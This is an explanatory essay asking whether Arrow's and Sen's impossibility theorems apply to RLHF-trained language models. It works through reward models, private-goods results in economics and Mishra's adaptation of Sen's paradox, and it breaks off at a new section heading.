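# Does one AI model make a single collective choice when every prompt gets its own answer?

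## The question: what is being chosen when a model is trained on many people's judgements

Social choice theory is the branch of economics and philosophy that studies how people with different preferences can reach one decision. Its best-known result, a theorem published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951, shows that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking meets a short list of conditions that each look modest. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also combine the judgements of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask people to compare answers and then train the model towards the preferred kind. Because people disagree about answers, some researchers treat this as a form of voting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews RLHF as implicit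 voting, and Abhilash Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to it in 2023.

An election gives a whole country one president, but a language model gives a different answer to every question, so it is not obvious that the people whose judgements it was trained on share any outcome. One position is that they share none, so Arrow's theorem does not apply. The opposing position is that the whole model is the shared outcome, because a single set of learned numbers produces all the answers. Deciding between these positions requires knowing what the training procedure does with people's judgements.

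### From comparisons to a trained model

A prompt x is the text the model receives, either a single question or the conversation so far. A response y is the text it produces. A policy π gives a probability distribution over responses for every prompt, and π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. A deployed chatbot implements one policy. It draws its responses at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses even though the probabilities are the same. The probabilities for all prompts and all users come from the same learned numbers, called the shared weights.

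*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use human feedback to change such a policy. They begin with a base policy, a model that has already learned to continue text and has had some further training on examples. Annotators then read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. The annotators need not be users of the finished product. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI among the places where earlier projects recruited them. The comparisons give an estimate of P(y ≻ y′ | x), the share of the annotator population that prefers y to y′ as a response to x.

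Nobody can compare every pair of possible responses, so developers fit a function to the comparisons they have. This reward model, r(x, y), scores any response to any prompt, including responses that no annotator has seen. The usual fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

A score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that an annotator prefers y to y′. On the standard reading, the other 27 per cent is noise around one true score, but the fitted gap would also be 1 if 73 in every 100 annotators firmly preferred y and the other 27 just as firmly preferred y′. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators really do disagree, fitting the reward model combines their preferences rather than only estimating a score.

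The last step trains the policy against the reward model. Developers look for the π that maximises, on average over prompts,

(average reward of the responses that π gives to x) − (1/β) · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_base(·|x)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the number β controls how far the new policy may drift from the base policy. If developers could pick any rule whatever as their policy, the problem would split into one small problem per prompt, each with the solution

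π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · e^(β·r(x, y)).

If the base policy gives two responses equally often and their scores differ by 1, the trained policy gives the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 95 per cent of the time at β = 3. A minority of 27 per cent can therefore end up with 5 per cent of the output. In the formula, the solution for one prompt depends only on the scores at that prompt, and much of the later argument relies on this. An actual policy can't set each prompt's distribution fully independently, because the same weights compute all of them. Direct preference optimisation, a common variant, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it also produces one set of weights.

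### Arrow's theorem

Take a set of alternatives and a finite number of people, each of whom ranks all the alternatives from better to worse, with ties allowed. A list with one ranking for each person is a preference profile. A social welfare function is a rule that turns profiles into a collective preference among the same alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

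- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the alternatives, perhaps with ties, and it is transitive. If A is collectively at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Unanimity, or the weak Pareto condition: if everyone strictly prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
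- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever the others prefer.

The theorem is that, with more than two alternatives, no social welfare function satisfies all five. With exactly two, majority voting does.

The difficulty arises because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a user asks whether to report a colleague who pads his expenses, and the possible answers are A (report him), B (talk to him first) and C (stay out of it). One annotator ranks them ABC, another BCA and another CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model cannot produce such a cycle, because it gives each answer a score and scores can always be put in order. It therefore meets the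 social ordering condition automatically, so a procedure that fits it only to people's rankings, whatever they are, must break one of the other conditions. Conitzer and colleagues report that the usual lesson in the wider literature on voting rules is to relax independence, since keeping it leads to dictators, small ruling groups or people with vetoes.

Arrow's theorem might not apply to language models for two other reasons. Its framework covers rankings, so it excludes people who give scores or grades instead. Annotators may also be giving evidence about, say, what is harmful, rather than voting. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) develops this distinction. Neither reason affects whether the outcome is shared.

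### What the alternatives could be

Arrow was thinking of alternatives as social states, full descriptions of what everyone in a society gets, but his theorem holds for alternatives of any kind. Its meaning for a language model depends on what the alternatives are, and different papers use different ones.

On the narrowest reading, the alternatives are the possible responses to a single prompt. Much of the theory works this way for convenience. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training with people whose tastes differ, drops the prompt from the notation in its background section and makes every claim there conditional on each prompt. On this reading, the expenses question is a small election and Arrow's theorem applies to it directly, provided that the annotators are the electorate. Giving each prompt its own output doesn't remove disagreement about the output for any one prompt. Conitzer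 and colleagues find this reading useful but point out that it doesn't settle how to generalise beyond a single prompt.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, instead take each alternative to be a prompt together with a response. They acknowledge that annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, but they define alternatives this way because the aim is one global reward function that can score any prompt-response pair. This describes the reward model well, but it is an odder account of what people collectively choose, because it calls for ranking a good answer about tax against a good answer about poetry. Dai and Fleisig assume that such comparisons make sense, but the training procedure does not need them. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes neither the score gaps in the Bradley–Terry formula nor the policy that maximises the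 training objective. This is an inference from the two formulas, not a point Dai and Fleisig make. Training also does not select a winning pair, and Dai and Fleisig themselves contrast the single winner of an election with the reward function that RLHF produces.

The broadest reading treats a whole policy, or the parameter setting that produces it, as one alternative. This comes closest to what a company releases. Conitzer and colleagues consider the set of all parameter settings and call it "conceptually intractable". They add that asking people to rank neural networks by inspecting their weights would be neither natural nor informative. Even with only two possible responses to each of 100 prompts, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, policies that always give the same response to the same prompt. A set of that size can still have a simple structure. Conitzer and colleagues mention a similar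 case, in which a group must accept or reject each of many propositions, where the set of alternatives is huge but easy to understand.

Policies can also be compared without asking anyone to survey them in full. In a method described by Halpern and colleagues, a random annotator sees a random prompt with one response drawn from each of two policies, and picks the response they prefer. The policy that wins more than half the time counts as collectively preferred. Because this method averages over single prompts, it cannot capture preferences about how answers fit together. For example, a person may want a chatbot to give the same account of an election to everyone who asks, however they word the question.

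### The reply and the rejoinder

The following argument against applying Arrow's theorem is a reconstruction, and none of the works named here presents it in this form.

1. Arrow's theorem creates a difficulty only where people must all live with the same outcome.
2. A policy gives each prompt its own distribution over responses.
3. The feasible set, meaning the policies that developers can actually bring about, is a product set: they can choose the response to each prompt without restricting the response to any other.
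4. Users have self-regarding preferences, which depend only on the answers that they themselves receive.
5. Users who want different answers send different prompts.
6. Developers can therefore give each user the answers that she ranks highest, and no collective ranking is needed.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the closest published argument. It treats Arrow's theorem as a real obstacle to the usual method, and so as a reason to fit models to individuals instead of to one set of preferences for everybody. The reply above makes the bolder claim that the theorem never applied to the usual method.

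The rejoinder is also a reconstruction, though parts of it have authors.

7. One set of shared weights produces the responses to all prompts, and in standard RLHF one reward model scores them all.
8. Fixing the response to one prompt therefore restricts or changes the responses to others, a condition called coupling.
9. Developers release the resulting policy to everyone.
10. The outcome that people face is therefore a policy, and it is the same policy for all of them.
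11. More than two policies are feasible, and people's rankings of them can vary as widely as the theorem requires.
12. No way of ranking policies collectively can therefore satisfy all of Arrow's conditions.

Halpern and colleagues make the point about coupling for reward models, whose scores all depend on the same parameters, but they use it to explain a different failure, not to answer the reply. The idea that disagreement has to end in one model appears in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* by Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026). They hold that alignment, the task of making an AI system behave as people want, becomes a social choice problem once the system's decisions affect more than one person.

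The rejoinder depends on more than shared weights. Premise 8, on coupling, is partly an empirical claim, and a large enough network might let developers change one answer while keeping almost all the others the same. Premise 11, on the variety of people's rankings, could be false even if all the earlier premises are true. People who care only about their own answers will be indifferent between two policies that give them the same answers, and this alone rules out many of the profiles that Arrow's first condition allows.

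### An output per prompt and an output per user

Premise 5, that users who want different answers send different prompts, is easy to overlook and often false. π(y|x) is the probability of response y given prompt x, and it doesn't depend on who the user is. So if a software engineer and a first-year student both type "explain recursion", the model gives them the same distribution over explanations. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* uses a similar pair to show how much users' needs can differ.

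The conflict remains even if the model chooses its answers at random. Suppose that it gives a terse explanation with probability p and a long one otherwise, and that the engineer wants p as high as possible while the student wants it as low as possible. They may receive different texts on a given day, but the same p applies to both, and any change to it that pleases one displeases the other. Avoiding every conflict of this kind requires a separate output for each user, which means a policy of the form π(y|x, u), where u identifies the user. A separate output for each prompt is enough only when the prompt contains the relevant facts about its sender. It sometimes does, since x can include the earlier conversation and a user can write that she is a beginner.

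The dispute over terse or long answers is a real conflict, but it isn't an Arrow problem. Although p can take infinitely many values, each person either always prefers a higher p or always prefers a lower one, so majority voting never produces a cycle.

### Where a shared outcome could come from

The rejoinder runs together three different reasons for thinking that an outcome is shared. They can occur separately, and each has its own remedy.

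A limit on which policies are feasible can put people who send different prompts in conflict. Suppose a patient asks a model a medical question and a client asks it a legal one, and each answer can be cautious or frank. If developers can produce all four combinations, the feasible policies form a product set, and the choice of answer for the patient doesn't restrict the choice for the client. If the model can only be cautious on both or frank on both, a patient who wants caution and a client who wants frankness are in conflict, although neither will ever see the other's answer. The remedy would be technical, either a more flexible model or separate models.

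People may also care about answers given to others. Someone who will never ask a chatbot how to make a poison can still want it to refuse those who do, and making the model more flexible will not remove that preference. Dai and Fleisig make a related distinction between preferences that developers can personalise and judgements that must affect all users. The weight of this reason depends on whose preferences count and how they are measured. Wojtowicz and colleagues define a person's welfare as an average over all the choices that the model faces in use, without separating out the queries she sends herself, so every answer counts towards everyone's welfare. The training data also tend to fit this broader definition, because an annotator who compares two replies to a stranger's question is judging something she will not receive. Reading her choice as a preference about her own answers would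 take an extra argument.

Finally, there may be one release decision that covers everyone. Even if engineers could in principle tune every answer separately, at release they choose from a handful of finished versions. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) treats those versions as the alternatives and the affected parties as the voters. A developer can soften the choice by sending each conversation to a version picked at random, as companies routinely do when they test or phase in a release, but everyone then shares the same odds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict version refuses 10 per cent of requests and gives harmful replies to 0.1 per cent, while a permissive one refuses 2 per cent and gives harmful replies to 0.9 per cent. A customer who insists on fewer than 4 per cent refusals needs the strict version to handle less than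 a quarter of the conversations. A safety group that insists on fewer than 0.4 per cent harmful replies needs it to handle more than five eighths. No split satisfies both, and they will also disagree about the option of keeping last month's model.

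## Private goods: when each person receives a separate bundle

Economists distinguish private goods, such as an apple, which one person consumes, from public goods, such as street lighting, which everyone receives in the same amount. With private goods, each person can receive something different, as when a shop sells apples to one customer and pears to another. If Arrow's theorem applied only to public goods, economics would offer a precedent for the claim that separate answers leave nothing to aggregate.

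### Social states already contain separate outcomes

A social state, as Arrow (1963) describes it in *Social Choice and Individual Values*, covers how much of every commodity each person holds, the work each person does, the resources that go into production, and collective activities such as municipal services. If Ann swaps her apples for Ben's pears, the result is a different social state. Ann and Ben share a state even though they eat different things, because each state describes them both and only one can come true.

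A problem can therefore fit Arrow's framework even when each person gets a separate outcome. But as with policies, people who care only about their own share cannot have every ranking that his first condition allows. The usual proof constructs particular combinations of rankings, some of which may not be possible for such people.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to private goods, as Le Breton and Weymark (2002) explain in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, a survey of the theorems in this area. The 1951 edition of Arrow's book assumed only that there were three alternatives which people could rank in any way at all, a set now known as a free triple. Arrow showed that free triples exist with private goods even when people are selfish and always want more, and concluded that his theorem covered private goods. In 1957 Blau found that the theorem was wrong as stated.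 One free triple is not enough, because someone who dictates the ranking of three states may have no power over the rest. The corrected theorem assumes an unrestricted domain, in which people can rank all the alternatives in any way, so economists had to prove separately what happens with private goods.

### Buchanan's contrast between a market and a vote

*Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (Buchanan, 1954) objects to the idea of a collective preference. In a sentence quoted in *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017), Buchanan wrote that voting and the market both rest on an individualism that "presumes no social utility". If there is no social utility, failing to discover one is not a flaw in either institution. DBx adds that the point of democracy is to give each person a say, since there is no "will of the people" to find.

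That sentence groups voting and the market together. Buchanan compared them in his second 1954 article, "Individual Choice in Voting and the Market". The following contrast is a reconstruction in modern terms, not his wording. When a town votes on whether to build a library or a swimming pool, the losing side gets what the winners chose. When Ann buys apples, Ben can still buy pears, and nobody has to decide which fruit is better for the two of them together. The market produces a social state without anyone ranking the possible social states.

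Boettke and Leeson, in *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, also read Arrow's theorem as a result about voting. They use it against market socialism, which they say needs either a stable social welfare function or democratic decisions to allocate resources. This reading is narrower than Arrow's definitions, because Arrow defines a social welfare function without reference to ballots. A market also turns preferences into a social state, so it makes sense to ask which of Arrow's conditions it meets.

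There is also a practical reason to want a collective ranking. Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) notes that legislatures usually compare proposals two at a time, and gives the example of federal aid to education. Congress could give no aid, aid public schools only, or aid other schools as well. If majority preferences over three such proposals form a cycle, the order of the votes determines which one wins. Buchanan's side can accept this about legislatures and still deny that shoppers face the same problem. Whether they do depends on what is available to them.

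### When everyone can have her favourite

Suppose there are n people. A social state is a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) that gives each person i a bundle xᵢ, and person i's preferences are self-regarding if she ranks states by xᵢ alone. The feasible set A is a product set if A = A₁ × … × Aₙ, where Aᵢ is the menu of bundles available to person i. Suppose each menu contains a bundle xᵢ* that person i likes at least as much as any other on it.

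1. The state x* = (x₁*, …, xₙ*) is feasible, because A contains every combination of choices.
2. For any other feasible state y, person i likes xᵢ* at least as much as yᵢ, and since she cares about nothing else, she likes x* at least as much as y.
3. Step 2 holds for every person, so x* is at the top of everybody's ranking.

Choosing x* doesn't require anyone to weigh Ann's preferences against Ben's. In any state where Ann lacks a favourite bundle, she could be given one without making Ben worse off. Arrow's unanimity condition is slightly too weak to rule out such states, because Ben, who already has his favourite, doesn't strictly prefer the change. The strong Pareto condition rules them out by forbidding the choice of y over x when somebody prefers x and nobody prefers y.

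The rule that always selects everyone's favourites breaks Arrow's condition against dictators, but harmlessly. In the version of the theorem that deals with choices instead of rankings, Le Breton and Weymark define a dictator as a person for whom the group always chooses something she ranks highest among the feasible states. By that definition everyone is a dictator here. The condition is meant to prevent one person's wishes from overriding everyone else's, and this rule overrides no one's wishes. Le Breton and Weymark similarly consider the condition inappropriate for a single public good that everybody always wants more of.

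Suppose Ann ranks bundles of a apples and p pears by a²p, and Ben ranks them by ap². Both like both fruits, but Ann leans towards apples and Ben towards pears. A shop stocks 24 of each fruit and lets each customer take up to 12 pieces in total. Ann's best choice is 8 apples and 4 pears, which scores 8² × 4 = 256, compared with 216 for 6 of each and 243 for 9 apples and 3 pears. Likewise, Ben's best choice is 4 apples and 8 pears. The shop can serve both, and still could if Ben's tastes changed, because it has enough stock for any two choices.

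If the shop stocked only 12 of each fruit, Ann and Ben could still both have their favourites, but only because their tastes differ. Two customers with Ann's tastes would want 16 apples in total. A product set lets everyone have their favourite at the same time whatever their tastes, while other feasible sets allow this only for some combinations of tastes. The argument also requires each person to care only about their own bundle. If Ann minded what Ben ate, step 2 would fail, as it does in a well-known paradox of Amartya Sen's.

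### When the goods are scarce

Now let Ann and Ben divide one crate of 12 apples and 12 pears, with no limit on what either may take. Each of them would most like the whole crate, so no division is best for both. They can agree to avoid waste. A division is efficient if no other division would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. When both receive some of each fruit, this requires them to be willing to trade apples for pears at the same rate. If Ann has a apples and p pears, the condition is

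2p / a = (12 − p) / (2(12 − a)), which simplifies to p = 4a / (16 − a).

Every value of a between 0 and 12 gives an efficient division. Here are three of them.

| Division | Ann: apples, pears | Ben: apples, pears | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8, 4 | 4, 8 | 256 | 256 |
| Y | 4, 1⅓ | 8, 10⅔ | 21 | 910 |
| Z | 10⅔, 8 | 1⅓, 4 | 910 | 21 |

The scores only record each person's own ranking, so comparing Ann's 910 with Ben's 256 is meaningless. Ann puts Z first and Y last, and Ben does the reverse, so unanimity can't settle the choice. In his 1950 article, Arrow accepted more generally that identifying all the states in which nobody can gain without someone else losing is not enough to guide policy, a point he credited to Bergson, Lange and Samuelson.

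Trading in a market would lead to one of these divisions without anyone ranking them. If Ann and Ben start with 6 of each fruit and trade at one apple for one pear, Ann gives up 2 pears for 2 apples, Ben does the opposite, and they reach X. If Ann starts with 9 of each and Ben with 3, an apple trades for 1.4 pears, and Ann ends up with about 10.3 apples and 7.2 pears. The outcome depends on who owned the fruit at the beginning, which trade doesn't determine. Buchanan's point holds in a limited form, since people can divide scarce goods without a collective ranking once something else has settled who owns what.

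### What economists have proved

The theorems concern whether any rule for ranking social states can satisfy independence, unanimity and non-dictatorship when people have the preferences economists usually assume. These preferences are continuous, so tiny changes in a bundle never cause a jump in how much someone likes it. They are also strictly monotonic, so more of one good with no less of the others is always better, and convex, so a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the less preferred one.

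Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite proved in 1979 that when there are at least two divisible public goods and people may have any preferences of this kind, every rule that satisfies independence and unanimity has a dictator. Their proof applies Arrow's theorem to each free triple separately, which shows that each one has a dictator. If two free triples share two alternatives, they must have the same dictator, because two people with opposite preferences can't both determine the ranking of the same pair. They then showed that chains of overlapping triples connect all the pairs that people could rank differently, so one person dictates all of those rankings. Everyone agrees on the remaining pairs.

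For private goods, the same method gives one person control over many comparisons, but not all. It works directly for two states only if every person could rank them either way, so it gives no answer when Ben gets the same bundle in both or more of everything in one. In 1983 Border used this gap to construct a rule that satisfies all three conditions when people care only about their own bundles and may end up with nothing. For Ann and Ben, the rule ranks states where both get something first, then those where only Ann does, then those where only Ben does, and last the state where neither does. Ben's preferences decide the order within the top group and the group where only he gets something, and Ann's decide the order within the group where only she does.

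Ben is not a dictator under this rule. He most prefers to have the whole crate, but that state ranks lower than every division in which both he and Ann get something. Unanimity holds because a move to a higher group always gives something to a person who had nothing. The rule is still a poor way to divide fruit. Among the states in which both get something, only Ben's preferences count. Donaldson and Weymark pointed out in 1988 that the rule doesn't even have a best division of a fixed stock. Moving fruit from Ann to Ben is always an improvement as long as she keeps something, but taking her last piece drops the state into a lower group.

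The gap closes if nobody can end up with nothing. Bordes and Le Breton (1989), in *Arrovian theorems with private alternatives domains and selfish individuals*, gave a general condition under which self-regarding preferences over a product set of states lead to a dictator. With at least two goods and the usual preferences, the condition holds if every bundle contains a positive amount of at least one good, or of every good. Border had already proved the impossibility for the case where everyone gets some of every good. The proof uses intermediate bundles. Ann must prefer 8 of each fruit to 4 of each, so no free triple contains both bundles. But she could rank 9 apples and 3 pears above or below either bundle, including between them. The dictator's power over the two intermediate comparisons then extends to the original one. No bundle can serve as an intermediate between 8 of each and nothing,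 because Ann prefers every other bundle to nothing.

These results do not assume scarcity. When the total supply is fixed, as with the crate, the set of states is no longer a product set. In 1995 Bordes, Campbell and Le Breton proved an impossibility for this case too, covering divisions in which everyone gets some of every good. The two-person case needed a new argument because it has no free triples. Suppose Ann could receive 9 apples and 2 pears, 4 of each, or 2 apples and 9 pears. She could rank these in any order. Ben would get 3 apples and 10 pears, 8 of each, or 10 apples and 3 pears. He can't rank 8 of each last, because it contains more of both fruits than an even mixture of the other two. Bordes, Campbell and Le Breton therefore linked triples that only one of the two people could rank freely.

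Goods that can't be divided give a similar result, with one small exception. Suppose that each of n students must get one of n different rooms and cares only about her own. Bordes and Le Breton showed in 1990 that no rule for ranking the assignments satisfies the three conditions if n is 4 or more. With three students, the six possible assignments form two groups of three, and within each group no student gets the same room twice. A rule can rank the whole first group above the second, using one student's preferences to order the first group and another student's to order the second. This never violates unanimity, because for any two assignments from different groups, some student gets the same room in both and so has no preference between them. The rule satisfies all three conditions, but it ignores the third student's preferences.

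### Why ranking every state is harder than choosing one

Bordes and Le Breton proved an impossibility theorem in 1989 for a product set with self-regarding preferences. Under the same two assumptions, there is a state that everyone ranks first, as shown earlier. The two results are compatible because the theorem requires a ranking of all the states, while the earlier argument only requires choosing one.

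The shop with 24 of each fruit could give Ann and Ben 9 apples and 2 pears each, 4 apples and 4 pears each, or 2 apples and 9 pears each. Either of them could rank these three states in any order, so Arrow's theorem applies to the states just as it does to three candidates in an election. But the shop never needs to rank the states, because it can give each customer their favourite of the three bundles.

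A complete ranking must cover the case where only these three states are available. The three states do not form a product set, because the combinations in which Ann gets one bundle and Ben another are missing. Two states that differ in both Ann's and Ben's bundles do not form a product set either. Ranking all the states in a product set therefore involves comparisons that resemble choices from feasible sets where one person's bundle restricts another's.

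Arrow proved in 1959 that if a group must be ready to choose from every finite set of alternatives, and its choices are consistent, then it behaves exactly as if it had a collective ranking. Consistency here means that if the set of options shrinks and some of the group's choices remain available, the group chooses exactly those. When only certain feasible sets can arise, the requirement is weaker, and Le Breton and Weymark report more mixed results.

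One possibility result covers dividing a fixed stock of goods when some may go unused. The group must be able to choose a division for any stock that contains some of every good, but it never has to choose between just any two divisions. Trading from equal shares, as Ann and Ben did to reach X, then satisfies all of Arrow's conditions for choices and also treats people symmetrically. It meets the consistency condition trivially, because an efficient division uses the entire stock, so it becomes impossible if the stock shrinks.

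This result also assumes that any bundle with some of every good is better than any bundle that lacks one. Taken literally, this contradicts the survey's other assumptions. Even a tiny amount of each fruit would have to be better than ten apples alone. By continuity, having nothing would then be at least as good as having ten apples, but strict monotonicity makes ten apples better than nothing. The argument still works if more has to be better only among bundles that contain some of every good, as it is for Ann and Ben. Both the contradiction and the fix are inferences from the survey's definitions.

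When the feasible sets come from production as well as exchange, some rules still satisfy the conditions, but the known example is hard to defend. It divides the possible preference profiles into two classes and makes a different person dictator in each. A profile's class depends on how people rank nearly empty bundles, which nobody would choose. Donaldson and Weymark proposed ruling this out by requiring choices to ignore preferences about inefficient states. No rule meets all the conditions if it must also satisfy the strong Pareto condition and be able to choose from every closed and bounded set of allocations that allows goods to go unused.

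Applied to language models, the reply depends on answers not being scarce, and the rejoinder is that the shared weights are scarce. If the reply is right, a developer who only has to release one policy can do so even though ranking every policy is impossible. If the shared weights rule out some combinations of answers, Ann and Ben may be like two people dividing one crate of apples, and the developer needs a way to decide between them. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can count the apples before dividing them, whereas developers may have to train a model to find out which combinations of answers its weights allow.

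## Sen's paradox and the three statements about a political party

The shop could give Ann and Ben their favourite fruit because neither of them minded what the other ate. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved a theorem that matters when people do mind. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies it to RLHF and concludes that democratic training can't respect the private preferences of more than one person.

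### Who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*

Sen starts from a common complaint that majority decisions are illiberal. If you want pink walls and most of your neighbours want you to have white ones, you should still get pink walls. His theorem concerns four conditions. Two of them are Arrow's: unanimity and an unrestricted domain, often called universal domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the other two in roughly this form:

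- Minimal liberty, which Sen's readers usually call minimal liberalism: at least two people each have a pair of alternatives that they alone decide. If such a person prefers x to y, so does the group, whatever the others think, and the same goes for y over x.
- Acyclicity: the collective preference never runs in a circle.

No rule meets all four conditions. Sen requires only acyclicity, which is weaker than the transitivity that Arrow required. Sen also doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, so giving up independence, the usual way to avoid Arrow's theorem, doesn't avoid Sen's.

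Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| State | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| x: Prude reads it | 2nd | 1st |
| y: Lewd reads it | 3rd | 2nd |
| z: nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd |

1. States y and z differ only in whether Lewd reads the book, so Lewd decides between them. He prefers y, which puts y above z.
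2. States z and x differ only in whether Prude reads it, so Prude decides. He prefers z, which puts z above x.
3. Both men prefer x to y, so unanimity puts x above y.

The collective preference is therefore a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing x makes Prude read the book when he would rather not, and choosing z keeps Lewd from reading it when he wants to. Choosing y respects both their rights, but they both prefer x.

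The third step depends on each man caring whether the other reads the book. If the choice moves from y to x, Prude has to read the book, which he dislikes, but Lewd doesn't get to, which Prude likes. Prude prefers x only because he minds Lewd reading the book more than he minds reading it himself. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy Prude having to read it even more. If Prude cared only about his own reading, he would prefer y to x, unanimity would no longer apply, and Lewd would get the book.

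One self-regarding person is enough to prevent a cycle when two people each decide only their own matters. Suppose Ann is self-regarding and Ben isn't. Every step that Ann decides, or that both agree on, makes her better off, and every step that Ben decides leaves her as well off as before, because she cares only about her own matters. A cycle ends where it began, so it can't include a step that makes Ann better off. It would have to consist only of Ben's steps, which would require his preferences to be circular.

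If everyone is self-regarding, rights and unanimity support each other. Only Ann then has a preference about the colour of her walls, so the strong Pareto condition already gives her pink ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia article calls preferences like Prude's and Lewd's "meddlesome" and lists restricting the domain to more tolerant preferences as one way out of the paradox.

### What Mishra takes from the theorem

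Mishra supposes that the annotators, whom he calls reinforcers, are representative of the users. They rank stretches of conversation, each a sequence of prompts and answers. To show that the voting rule matters, he supposes that 30 per cent rank three conversations 1, 2, 3, while 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. Conversation 2 has the most first places, so it wins for everybody if the rule counts only those. If the rule instead eliminates the conversation with the fewest first places, conversation 3 drops out and conversation 1 wins for everybody, beating conversation 2 by 55 per cent to 45. (Mishra's text swaps the two results.)

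He then turns to Sen's theorem. He takes a person's protected domain to be the pairs of alternatives that differ only in features private to that person. His candidates include a user's own definition of harmlessness, such as an expectation that the system will avoid certain stereotypes about gender or race, and a student's wish not to encounter language that she considers racist. He infers from Sen's theorem that no RLHF model built by democratic methods can respect every individual's private preferences, and that any such model will be misaligned with every user in some dimension.

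The last claim goes beyond the theorem. Sen proved only that for every rule, the conditions clash at some profile. It doesn't follow that they clash at every profile, or that every person loses something when they do. The theorem also doesn't show which condition a developer should give up. Standard RLHF already gives up minimal liberty, because it pools the comparisons and no annotator decides any pair alone.

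### The party example as printed

Mishra adapts Sen's story to three outputs from a model:

- Output 1 calls a political party, X, fascist.
- Output 2 denies that X is fascist.
- Output 3 describes X's agenda as too complicated for either label.

Annotator A strongly opposes X but would rather stay neutral than reveal a political leaning, and ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2. Annotator B is happy to take a side and ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that B's preference should decide between 2 and 3 because B feels strongly about it. He also lets B decide between 1 and 3, although in Sen's story that choice belongs to Prude, A's counterpart. This makes no difference here, since A and B both prefer 3 to 1.

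| Pair | A prefers | B prefers | What settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 3 | 3 | unanimity | 3 above 1 |
| 2 or 3 | 3 | 2 | B's right | 2 above 3 |
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 2 | nothing | open |

The ranking 2, 3, 1 fits every line of the table, so there is no cycle. Mishra says that taking the outputs from only one annotator breaks the Pareto condition and leaves an inconsistency, but output 2 is B's favourite, so there is no other output that both A and B prefer. The model gives the answer that A likes least, which is an ordinary disagreement between A and B.

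To get Sen's cycle, B would have to rank the outputs 1, 2, 3, as Lewd ranks his three states. If A then decides between 1 and 3, 3 ranks above 1. B's choice between 2 and 3 puts 2 above 3, and since both prefer 1 to 2, this completes the cycle. But this ranking makes no sense for B as Mishra describes her, because she opposes the claim that X is fascist and would now want the model to make it. Lewd could put x first because x was something that happened to Prude, but output 1 doesn't happen to A any more than to B.

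Mishra could also have kept his printed rankings and changed the rights. Suppose A decides between 1 and 2 while B decides between 2 and 3. Then unanimity puts 3 above 1, A's choice puts 1 above 2, and B's choice puts 2 above 3, which is another cycle. So the theorem still holds despite the error in the example. If two annotators each have the final say over a pair of answers that everyone will receive, some combinations of preferences lead to a contradiction.

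It's hard to see why A and B should have that say. If both receive whatever the model produces, then switching from output 2 to output 3 changes what both of them read, so the difference isn't private to B. By Mishra's definition, neither of them has a protected pair. This objection, like the two repairs, is an inference from his text. It suggests that his adaptation lost an essential part of Sen's story, in which each state describes separately what Prude reads and what Lewd reads.

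### A separate answer for A and for B

We can restore that part by having A and B each ask the model about party X and each receive an answer. There are nine possible states, where (3, 2) means that A gets output 3 and B gets output 2. If both people are self-regarding and keep their printed rankings, they rank their own answers as follows, with A's ranking first and B's second.

| | B gets 1 | B gets 2 | B gets 3 |
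|---|---|---|---|
| A gets 1 | 2nd, 3rd | 2nd, 1st | 2nd, 2nd |
| A gets 2 | 3rd, 3rd | 3rd, 1st | 3rd, 2nd |
| A gets 3 | 1st, 3rd | 1st, 1st | 1st, 2nd |

Mishra's version allows only the states on the diagonal, where A and B get the same answer, and none of these is best for both. With all nine states available, the feasible set is a product set, and (3, 2) gives each person their favourite. This state also meets Sen's conditions, since each person decides their own answer and there is no state that both prefer. Allowing separate answers also resolves the repaired example. If B ranks the outputs 1, 2, 3, the model gives A output 3 and B output 1, so both again get their favourite.

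To reach all nine states reliably, the model needs some information about who is asking, as well as separate conversations. If A and B type the same question, an ordinary policy that gives output 2 half the time and output 3 the other half will reach (3, 2) only a quarter of the time.

### When people care what the model tells others

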